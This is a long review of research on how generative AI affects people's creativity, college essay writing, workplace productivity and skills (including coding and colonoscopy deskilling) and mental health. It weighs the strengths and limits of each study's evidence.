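The quality of the best idea in a pool depends on how widely quality varies, as well as on the average. This matters to a toy company that needs only one new product, even if it doesn't care whether the ideas it rejects resemble each other. If AI makes the average idea better but the pool narrower, the best idea may not improve.

Suppose ideas from people working alone average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Ideas from people using AI average 53, a gain close to Holzner and colleagues' estimate, but their standard deviation is only 8. If the scores follow a bell curve and the ideas are independent, the average score of the best idea would be as follows.

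| Number of ideas | Best idea without AI | Best idea with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 73.1 |

With these figures, AI helps a team choosing among three ideas but hurts a contest with a hundred entries. Near-duplicates would hurt the contest further, because nine breeze castles give the judges little more choice than one. But ideas can be similar in meaning and still differ in quality. If AI narrowed the range of topics but left the standard deviation of quality at 10, the best idea with AI would be 3 points better in every row.

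Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that AI made the best stories better than those especially creative people wrote alone. Because AI mainly helped weaker writers, an editor who wanted only the best story would have gained little from it and probably lost little. The experiment is weak evidence about exceptional work because it had only 293 very short stories and did not recruit professional writers.

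Li and colleagues put the choice between quality and variety into a formula. They converted both measures to standard-deviation units and gave each way of dividing the work an overall score:

U = u × variety + (1 − u) × creativity.

The best way to divide the work between people and AI depends on the weight u, which runs from 0 (only creativity counts) to 1 (only variety counts). An editor who will publish one story could set u close to 0, while the editor of an anthology would set it higher because readers will see all the stories together.

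## Creativity after AI use and in real-world writing

Most experiments on AI and creativity end when people hand in the work they did with the chatbot. Two early experiments also tested people afterward without it. Other researchers have since looked for a loss of variety in writing outside the laboratory. The most ambitious of these studies examined the essays of almost 373,000 college applicants.

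### A week with ChatGPT and a month without it

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students through a week of creative tasks. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who tested people on fractions.) Each day the students had up to three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. They also worked on a product problem, such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days. On the five days in between, 31 randomly chosen students could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, while the other 30 continued alone. In a survey a month later, both groups listed uses for a sponge.

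Raters who did not know which group a student was in scored every use for novelty and usefulness. Liu and colleagues added up each student's scores, so a longer list usually earned a higher total. They measured similarity with embeddings.

| | Novelty, control group | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control group | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, all alone | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
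| Days 2 to 6, average | 21.9 | 39.7 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, all alone | 13.0 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, all alone | – | – | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Once ChatGPT was no longer available, the students who had used it scored about the same as the control group. Liu and colleagues call this a return to baseline. With so few students, the study could have missed a real loss, but this is unlikely for novelty. The former ChatGPT users scored 4.6 points higher than the control group on day 7, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 9. The result for usefulness is less certain. Each group averaged about 27 points, and the interval for the difference runs from roughly 8 points lower for former ChatGPT users to 7 points higher.

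In the text, Liu and colleagues report no difference in novelty on day 30, but their table of statistical tests shows significantly higher novelty among former ChatGPT users (p = 0.038). These results are consistent if the day-30 scores in another table are averages per idea and the tests compare totals. Former ChatGPT users would then have listed about 5.4 uses each and the others about 4.2, with each use roughly as novel. The ChatGPT group had also listed about one more kind of use on day 1, before anyone had the chatbot, so the longer lists are not evidence that ChatGPT made them more creative.

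Some of the similarity between students' ideas remained. On day 30, the gap between the groups was 0.06, a little under half its average size while the students were using ChatGPT. The evidence from day 7 is weaker, with a gap of only 0.03. Liu and colleagues also plotted the ideas on a map based on their embeddings. The two groups' ideas covered equally large areas on day 7, and the former ChatGPT users' ideas covered a smaller area only on day 30. However, the former users' wording overlapped more than the control group's on both days. The case for an effect lasting a month therefore depends heavily on a single task, listing uses for a sponge, and a few unusual students could have changed the result.

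### The claim of permanent damage

In 2026 a much more alarming version of the study went viral. The blogger maroffo's *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026) quotes a post warning people who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming that their "creative ability may already be permanently damaged". Pulse Nigeria repeated the claim in a headline, *Using ChatGPT Could Permanently Damage Your Creativity, New Study Claims* (2026).

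Liu and colleagues found no such damage. Their students lost the boost from ChatGPT and did about as well as students who had never used it. maroffo points out that the post also borrowed from Barcaui's study, which measured memory, not creativity. Neither study lasted long enough to show a permanent effect.

Liu and colleagues found a lasting similarity among the ideas of the students as a group. This does not show that any student became less capable, though their abstract encouraged that misreading by saying that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run".

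Longer or heavier AI use could still weaken people's creativity. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) hypothesize such a loss, which they call creative atrophy, and outline ways to test for it.

### Ready-made ideas and coaching

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues tested whether the kind of help matters. They ran two preregistered experiments with 1,100 people in the United States and United Kingdom. In each, one group got ready-made output from GPT-4o, another got coach-style guidance, and a third got no help. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute and took a final test without help. Each session lasted 10 to 12 minutes.

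The first experiment tested divergent thinking by giving 460 people two minutes per object to list creative uses for things like a shoe or a tire. For the first three objects, one group saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o. The coached group saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with prompts such as combining the object with something else. An AI model trained on human ratings scored the ideas for originality.

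On the final object, people who had received strategies gave less original ideas than the control group, which had never had help (p = 0.009). Each person's ideas in the strategy group were also less varied (p = 0.017), and different people's ideas were more alike. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ clearly from the control group on any of these measures. All three groups listed about the same number of uses.

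The people who saw ready-made ideas may not have relied on them much. GPT-4o's suggestions scored 3.25 out of 5 for originality, almost half a point more than the ideas these participants submitted. They also submitted about two fewer ideas per object than they were shown. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people preferred to think of their own ideas. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who regularly copy a chatbot's ideas.

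The second experiment tested convergent thinking, which means finding the one answer that fits. In the Remote Associates Test, people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". The 640 participants first tried three such puzzles. GPT-4o gave one group the answers. It gave another group lists of words associated with each clue and encouraged them to make the connection themselves.

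On two final puzzles without help, people who had received guidance scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the control group (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6), or about a fifth of a puzzle per person. People who had received answers did not score detectably lower than the control group (p = 0.682). The difference between the guidance and answer groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.064).

This seems to conflict with the Turkish maths experiment, in which hints prevented the harm that ready-made solutions caused. But the Turkish students could discuss their own mistakes with a chatbot, whereas Kumar and colleagues' participants got one block of text that did not respond to what they wrote. The guidance for the word puzzles was also longer than the answers, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its length may have affected the results. The experiments show that this brief, generic coaching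 hurt later performance, but they do not show that coaching in general is worse than giving answers.

*Partnering with Generative AI*, the 2025 experiment on new uses for car parts, found that questions from a newer model made people's ideas more varied. The researchers suggest that thinking of a product requires people to identify a real need, so an AI's suggestions can inspire them without restricting them. However, they measured ideas that people had developed with the AI, so their results don't show how varied those people's ideas would be on a new task without it.

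### Three explanations for lasting similarity

De Rooij and Biskjaer examined whether the effects of using AI persist in a meta-analysis of studies published up to early 2026. According to Dolan, they pooled the studies that gave people new creative tasks after working with AI and found that participants' ideas were still more alike. The researchers call this a possible "rub-off" effect. There were few such studies, and if they included the experiments by Liu and Kumar, the pooled result is only partly independent of those experiments. De Rooij and Biskjaer also told Dolan that their findings do not show that using AI reduces creativity.

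One possible cause is fixation, where people who have seen an example keep reusing its features, often without noticing. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues with the image generator Midjourney. People who used it produced less varied and less original designs than people who used Google Image Search or no aid, and they often imitated elements of the AI's pictures. De Rooij and Biskjaer also compare their results to fixation. Fixation explains well why ideas are similar during AI use, but it is a less convincing explanation for similarity a month later on a different object. Kumar and colleagues' participants had seen GPT-4o's ideas only minutes before the test, yet their ideas for a new object were not clearly less original or less varied.

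People may instead learn a way of working from the AI. Someone who has watched ChatGPT go through decorations, tools and toys for five days might run through the same categories when thinking about a sponge. Kumar and colleagues' coached group fits this explanation, since it saw general strategies but no finished ideas. Liu and colleagues' results fit it less well, because a habit should be strongest just after the week with ChatGPT, but the gap in similarity was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7. The different objects or chance could explain this.

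The third possibility is that some students were still using AI. Liu and colleagues collected the day-30 answers in a survey rather than in the laboratory, and they do not describe any check that students worked alone. The ChatGPT group had spent five days learning how much the chatbot helped with this kind of task. Undeclared use would explain why the gap grew after the students left the laboratory.

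ChatGPT use would have to have been common to explain a gap of 0.06, though. When all 31 students in the group had ChatGPT, the gap averaged 0.13. If ideas were more alike only when both students in a pair used it, a gap of 0.06 would require 46% of pairs to consist of two users (0.06 / 0.13 = 0.46). About 68% of the students, or 21 of the 31, would then have to have used it (0.68² = 0.46). Fewer would be enough if the users' ideas also resembled those of students working alone.

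Asking students whether they used AI may not produce reliable answers. *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) describes a working paper in which only a minority of US college students said they used AI for tasks such as writing essays, but most said they knew others who did. This doesn't prove that students lied, because many of them could know the same few users. A supervised test without access to chatbots would be more reliable, since any similarity caused by undeclared use should disappear. If some similarity remained, researchers could check whether students were repeating particular examples they had seen or only following the same method.

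### College essays before and after ChatGPT

Applicants to US colleges have good reason to want their personal statements to stand out. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared statements by 372,793 applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release in 2022 and some after. They measured the variety of words, the variety of ideas across the sentences of one essay, and how much whole essays differed from each other.

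After ChatGPT's release, applicants' essays used more varied words but contained less varied ideas, and whole essays were more alike. For example, an applicant can write about "grit", "tenacity" and "perseverance" in three consecutive sentences that all make the same point. If thousands of applicants do this, their essays will also resemble each other.

*Impersonal Statements*, the first version of the study, covered 83,160 applicants. A later version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, covered four universities. The researchers found the same pattern in each version, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one university.

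With this many applicants, a statistically significant change could still be very small. If half the essays came from each period, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations in essay scores would usually be significant. De Rooij and Biskjaer's pooled estimate for real-world work was small.

### What else changed after 2022

A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier essays to estimate what the later ones would have been like without ChatGPT. This works only if nothing else would have changed the essays. In an invented example, average similarity between essays is 60, 61 and 62 in the three years before ChatGPT and 63, 64 and 65 in the three years after. The three-year average rises from 61 to 64, but similarity was already rising by one point a year, so ChatGPT may have had no effect.

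Several other things did change. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but still let applicants write about how race had affected their lives. Some universities then rewrote their essay questions. Many had also stopped requiring admission tests during the pandemic, which may have changed who applied. The pandemic also gave applicants in the earlier years a shared subject, which would have made their essays more alike and a later rise in similarity harder to find.

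Moon and colleagues report that the changes were strongest among applicants from minority groups, but these applicants also had the most reason to change what they wrote after the Supreme Court ruling. Some groups may also have used AI more. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) describes a review of tens of thousands of essays at a selective college. The review also found that language became more homogeneous after 2022. A larger change within a group therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI affects each member more strongly.

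Some before-and-after studies include a comparison group to deal with such problems. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025) compares over a million scientific abstracts by native and non-native English speakers, identified by the origins of their names. The two groups became more alike in the variety of their vocabulary after ChatGPT's release. A change in what journals wanted from everyone would not normally close the gap between them. Names are a rough guide to someone's first language, but this comparison is more informative than looking at one group alone. Convergence can also be welcome, since non-native speakers may have faced an unfair disadvantage before.

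### Rewriting old essays with AI

Moon and colleagues could not find a group of applicants who were certain to be unaffected by ChatGPT, but they also ran three controlled experiments. According to To Vima, students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to write new ones. Both the revised and the new essays had more varied words but less varied ideas, and they were less distinctive. The revised essays were more distinctive than the new ones.

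The researchers compared the AI versions with essays the students had already written, so a court ruling or a change in who applied can't explain the differences. The experiments show that AI can cause the pattern in the admissions data, but because the researchers had the participants use AI, they can't show how many applicants used it or how much of the change since 2022 it caused.

Moon and colleagues also found that raters judged the later essays more creative, even though the ideas were less varied. They attribute this to raters relying on varied vocabulary as a clue to varied thinking. The two tend to go together in people's own writing, but the link is weaker or even reversed in text written by AI, so raters who rely on vocabulary will overrate AI-assisted essays.

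Having raters consider many essays together did not help, although we might expect this to reveal repeated ideas. Moon and colleagues base their account partly on a mediation analysis, which has the same weakness here as in the surveys of critical thinking. A more direct test would be to change an essay's wording while keeping its ideas, and check whether its creativity rating rises.

It is less clear whether AI changes ideas when people ask it only to polish their wording. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 880,000 texts and found that AI rewriting kept the core content but made styles more alike. The rewriting reduced differences in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50%. This is compatible with the more varied words in the admissions essays, because AI could give every essay a similarly rich vocabulary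 and so make the writers harder to tell apart.

In contrast, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that AI altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct grammar. They took essays from 2021 that people had revised after expert feedback, and had AI models revise the original drafts with the same feedback. People's revisions moved the essays' embeddings slightly and in various directions, while the AI's moved them much further and mostly in the same direction. Some of this movement may only reflect the AI's typical phrasing, because embeddings mix meaning with style. But in a separate experiment in which people wrote essays, heavy use of AI led to almost 70% more essays that took no side on the question, which is a change in content.

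AI may also affect people who don't use it. Sourati told the University of Southern California's Dornsife College that if many people around him expressed themselves in a certain way, he would feel pressure to do the same to seem credible. An applicant who has never used ChatGPT could also copy its style from successful essays of recent years. Comparisons between users and non-users would then underestimate AI's influence, because the non-users' writing would be changing too.

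## Task performance and skill in the workplace

Employers mostly care about how well their staff perform with AI, because staff can normally keep using it. Workplace researchers have therefore mostly measured how much people produce and how quickly. Contractor and Reyes point out that only a few have checked whether workers build lasting skills.

### Early experiments with writers and consultants

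Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave about 450 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which cut the average time by 40% and raised the rated quality of the writing by 18%. Weaker writers gained most, so the gap between workers narrowed.

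ChatGPT mostly replaced people's own effort, so the higher ratings are not evidence of more careful thinking. People spent less of their time on rough drafts and more on ideas and editing. Two weeks later, people who had been given ChatGPT were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs. They evidently found it useful, but we can't tell from this whether they had become better or worse writers.

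Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran a similar experiment with 758 management consultants and GPT-4. Consultants with AI completed about 12% more product-development tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced clearly better work. The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. In it, consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

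"Jagged frontier" means that AI can do some tasks well and fail at others that look no harder. Like the people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the consultants did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, even though they were professionals doing familiar work. Newer models may well solve the brand problem, but consultants using them still have to recognize which tasks the AI fails at.

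### More code than finished software

Recent workplace studies have concentrated on programming, where companies keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The monthly average rose from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

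AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He and colleagues estimated a gain of 46% by comparing developers' output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two methods that compared AI users only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but productive developers may also have had more reason to use AI heavily.

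The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, reviewers still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before (3.1 × 21 / 39), but the number without any human comment roughly quadrupled (3.1 × 79 / 61).

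Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so the lighter checking caused no obvious increase in failures. That share doesn't measure how well they understood the code. A missing comment is also weak evidence of careless review, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work further towards the finished product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

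| What they counted | Output with AI compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human work, such as reviewing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is very low. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally, the output of a stage is

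output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). If human work stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code could add. To raise output further, people have to do more of the remaining work or hand some of it to AI, as the company in He and colleagues' study did with reviewing.

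Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, so they can't show how much the doubled output was worth at the company studied by He and colleagues.

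Researchers also disagree about who benefits. In Noy and Zhang's study, the weaker writers gained most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of roughly 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the experienced got the productivity gains. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains among junior and senior engineers. Beginners may benefit most when the AI's answer is good enough to submit, while experts may benefit most when someone has to find the mistakes in it.

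### Developers who felt faster than they were

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can tell how much AI helps them. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organization METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one.

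Tasks took the developers 19% longer on average when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, and those projects averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions that the AI missed. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could save a lot of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

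Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why they felt faster. Work can take less effort but more time, so the knowledge workers in Lee and colleagues' survey could have been right that AI reduced their effort, even if it saved them less time than they thought.

The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers returned, and this time AI reduced how long they took by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

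METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed some of the largest time savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but its data are very weak evidence of how much.

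Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question about value. Part of this gap may come from doing tasks that are quick with AI but not very important, such as building an interactive display of data. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine published work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

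### Endoscopists before and after routine AI use

Shen and Tamkin studied programmers who were learning something new. The best-known study of whether AI weakens skills that professionals already have is about doctors who used image-recognition software, not a chatbot, during colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious spots on the video.

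In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the day. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

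Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of these patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found growths in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and became less attentive without it. They cite a laboratory study in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system. But their own study is observational. Although the centres randomly chose the days with AI, they did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after its introduction. The study also had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, where detection might have fallen too.

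A change in screening during the study may also have contributed to the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the free capacity to treat more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or doctors may have worked faster. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which can strongly affect how many they find.

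The results with AI switched on are another reason for caution. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which such software raised detection by a relative 21%. That increase would bring the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when they had AI. The Polish data fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection both with and without the software. Alternatively, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI had weakened doctors' unaided performance in the earlier trials too, which made the software look more helpful than it was.

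The fall was also larger among the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies done without AI after it was introduced, but account for about two thirds of the overall fall in detection. Their rate before AI may have been unusually high by chance, in which case it would have fallen anyway. However, most of the doctors with enough colonoscopies to compare did worse afterwards, so the decline was not limited to one or two people.

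### Later studies of endoscopists

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

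| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance differed detectably between the first and last phases. This doesn't rule out a modest loss, since the interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

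The two studies also tested doctors at different stages of AI use. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, so they might have paid less attention on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had developed a habit of relying on AI but had not lost their ability to find growths.

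A Japanese team led by Okumura followed doctors at one centre for three years and also found no decline in their performance on colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software. Doctors may also improve through ordinary practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

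In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question.

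### Boredom after working with AI

People may also do worse without AI because they lose interest in the work. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied ordering puzzles.) In four online experiments, 3,562 people in total did tasks that resembled office work, such as writing an email. Some did the first task with a chatbot and others did it alone. Everyone then did a different task without AI.

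Participants did better on the first task with the chatbot, but this advantage disappeared on the second. People who switched from AI to working alone also reported less intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and more boredom, but they felt more in control once they were working by themselves.

Wu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to conditions for the first task, but the participants rated their feelings only minutes after losing the chatbot. As in the other short experiments, the effect might soon fade. Employees also have reasons to keep working that online volunteers lack, including colleagues, careers and pay that depends on results. The experiments therefore can't show whether someone who alternates between assisted and solo work for a year would enjoy the job less.

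### Customer-support agents who learned from AI

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best evidence that workers can learn from AI while doing their jobs. The study covered 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an assistant based on a large language model. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

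The assistant sometimes broke down, which let the researchers see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The improvement was larger among those who had used it for longer and had followed its suggestions more closely. This suggests that agents had learned from the assistant rather than merely passing on its replies.

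The company did not randomly assign the assistant, and agents who followed its advice closely may already have been more eager to improve. Speed during an outage is also a limited measure of skill, because an agent can finish a chat quickly without solving the customer's problem. Still, the results show that unassisted performance can improve even when people use AI mainly to get answers.

Support agents improved and the Polish endoscopists apparently did not, perhaps because the two groups got different kinds of help from AI. An agent sees a complete reply, decides whether to send it and finds out how the customer responds. Customers often have the same problems, so the agent can reuse a good reply from memory. The colonoscopy software shows a doctor where to look but doesn't teach a better way of searching. Most of the doctors also had decades of experience, so they had less to learn than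 the agents.

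## Surveys and trials on mental health

Americans who use AI every day report slightly more symptoms of depression than those who don't, but people who already feel low may use AI more. Researchers have tested whether chatbots change how people feel by randomly assigning volunteers to different kinds of conversation, usually for a few weeks. Other trials have tested chatbots built to treat or prevent mental illness, but we can't apply their results to ordinary use of ChatGPT.

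### Depression among daily AI users

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed an online survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, which asks how often they had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and a score of 10 or more usually means a doctor should consider referring the person for treatment.

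Of the daily users, 32.0% scored at least 10, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and whether people lived in a city, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of scoring that high (95% interval 1.15 to 1.46).

The 29% increase is in the odds, not in the number of people who were depressed. Odds 1.29 times as high would raise a share of 25.9% to about 31%, so daily use goes with about 5 more people in every 100 scoring at least 10, with an interval from about 3 to 8.

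The difference in average scores was also small. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI caused depression, we might expect the heaviest users to score highest, although these estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

The association was strongest among people aged 45 to 64 (odds ratio 1.54), followed by those aged 25 to 44 (1.32). It was not statistically significant among people aged 18 to 24 or over 64. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes it as particularly strong among "younger users". Only 214 of the youngest participants used AI daily, so the survey could have missed an association in that group.

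### Why distressed people may turn to chatbots

As in the surveys of critical thinking, cause and effect could run the other way, with poor mental health leading people to use AI. Chatbots are available at any hour, cost little or nothing, and let people discuss their problems without telling anyone they know. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an October 2025 survey of 1,805 US adults under 50, 35% said they used AI at least weekly for mental health support, and 5.5% regularly spent hours discussing their problems with it.

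Many of these people may have had few alternatives. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of over 80,000 US students in which 76% said they needed help with emotional or mental health problems, but only 38% had received professional support in the past year. Lack of time, limited access and fear of being judged kept many students from getting support.

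Perlis and colleagues found that personal use of AI was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. We would expect this if unhappy people go to chatbots for comfort, since employees who are told to use AI aren't choosing it because of their mood. We would also expect it if personal conversations with chatbots do harm. Perlis and colleagues state that their data are equally consistent with AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither. Adjusting for social media use made no difference, but they could not account for existing psychiatric diagnoses.

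*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, also found that depressive symptoms were related to what students used generative AI for, but not to how often they used it. Students who used it to search for information reported slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing help or companionship reported slightly more. All these relationships were very weak, with standardized coefficients below 0.1.

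### Following the same people over time

If AI use causes depression, heavier users should become more depressed over time than similar people who use it less. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, looked for this pattern in three earlier waves of the same survey project. They used target trial emulation, which means analysing observational data as much like a randomized trial as possible. Using statistical weights, they compared people who used AI at least several times a week with less frequent users on their depression scores at a later wave.

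Frequent users' scores were 0.18 points lower at follow-up, with an interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. The data are compatible with no effect and make an average increase of more than about half a point unlikely. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers' conclusion that earlier survey findings "may have arisen from confounding".

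This is better evidence about causation than the larger survey, but only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants (16.3%) returned for the follow-up, and people who became seriously depressed may have been less likely to return. Also, many frequent users had been using AI before the first measurement. If AI had already affected them, comparing their later scores with those of people who were equally depressed at that point would miss the effect.

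Studies of companionship are less reassuring. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for company, and this use seemed to make them lonelier later, so each may cause the other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, which the paper links to less contact with other people. In both studies people chose whether to talk to a chatbot, so confounding could explain part of the results.

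### Four weeks of daily conversations with ChatGPT

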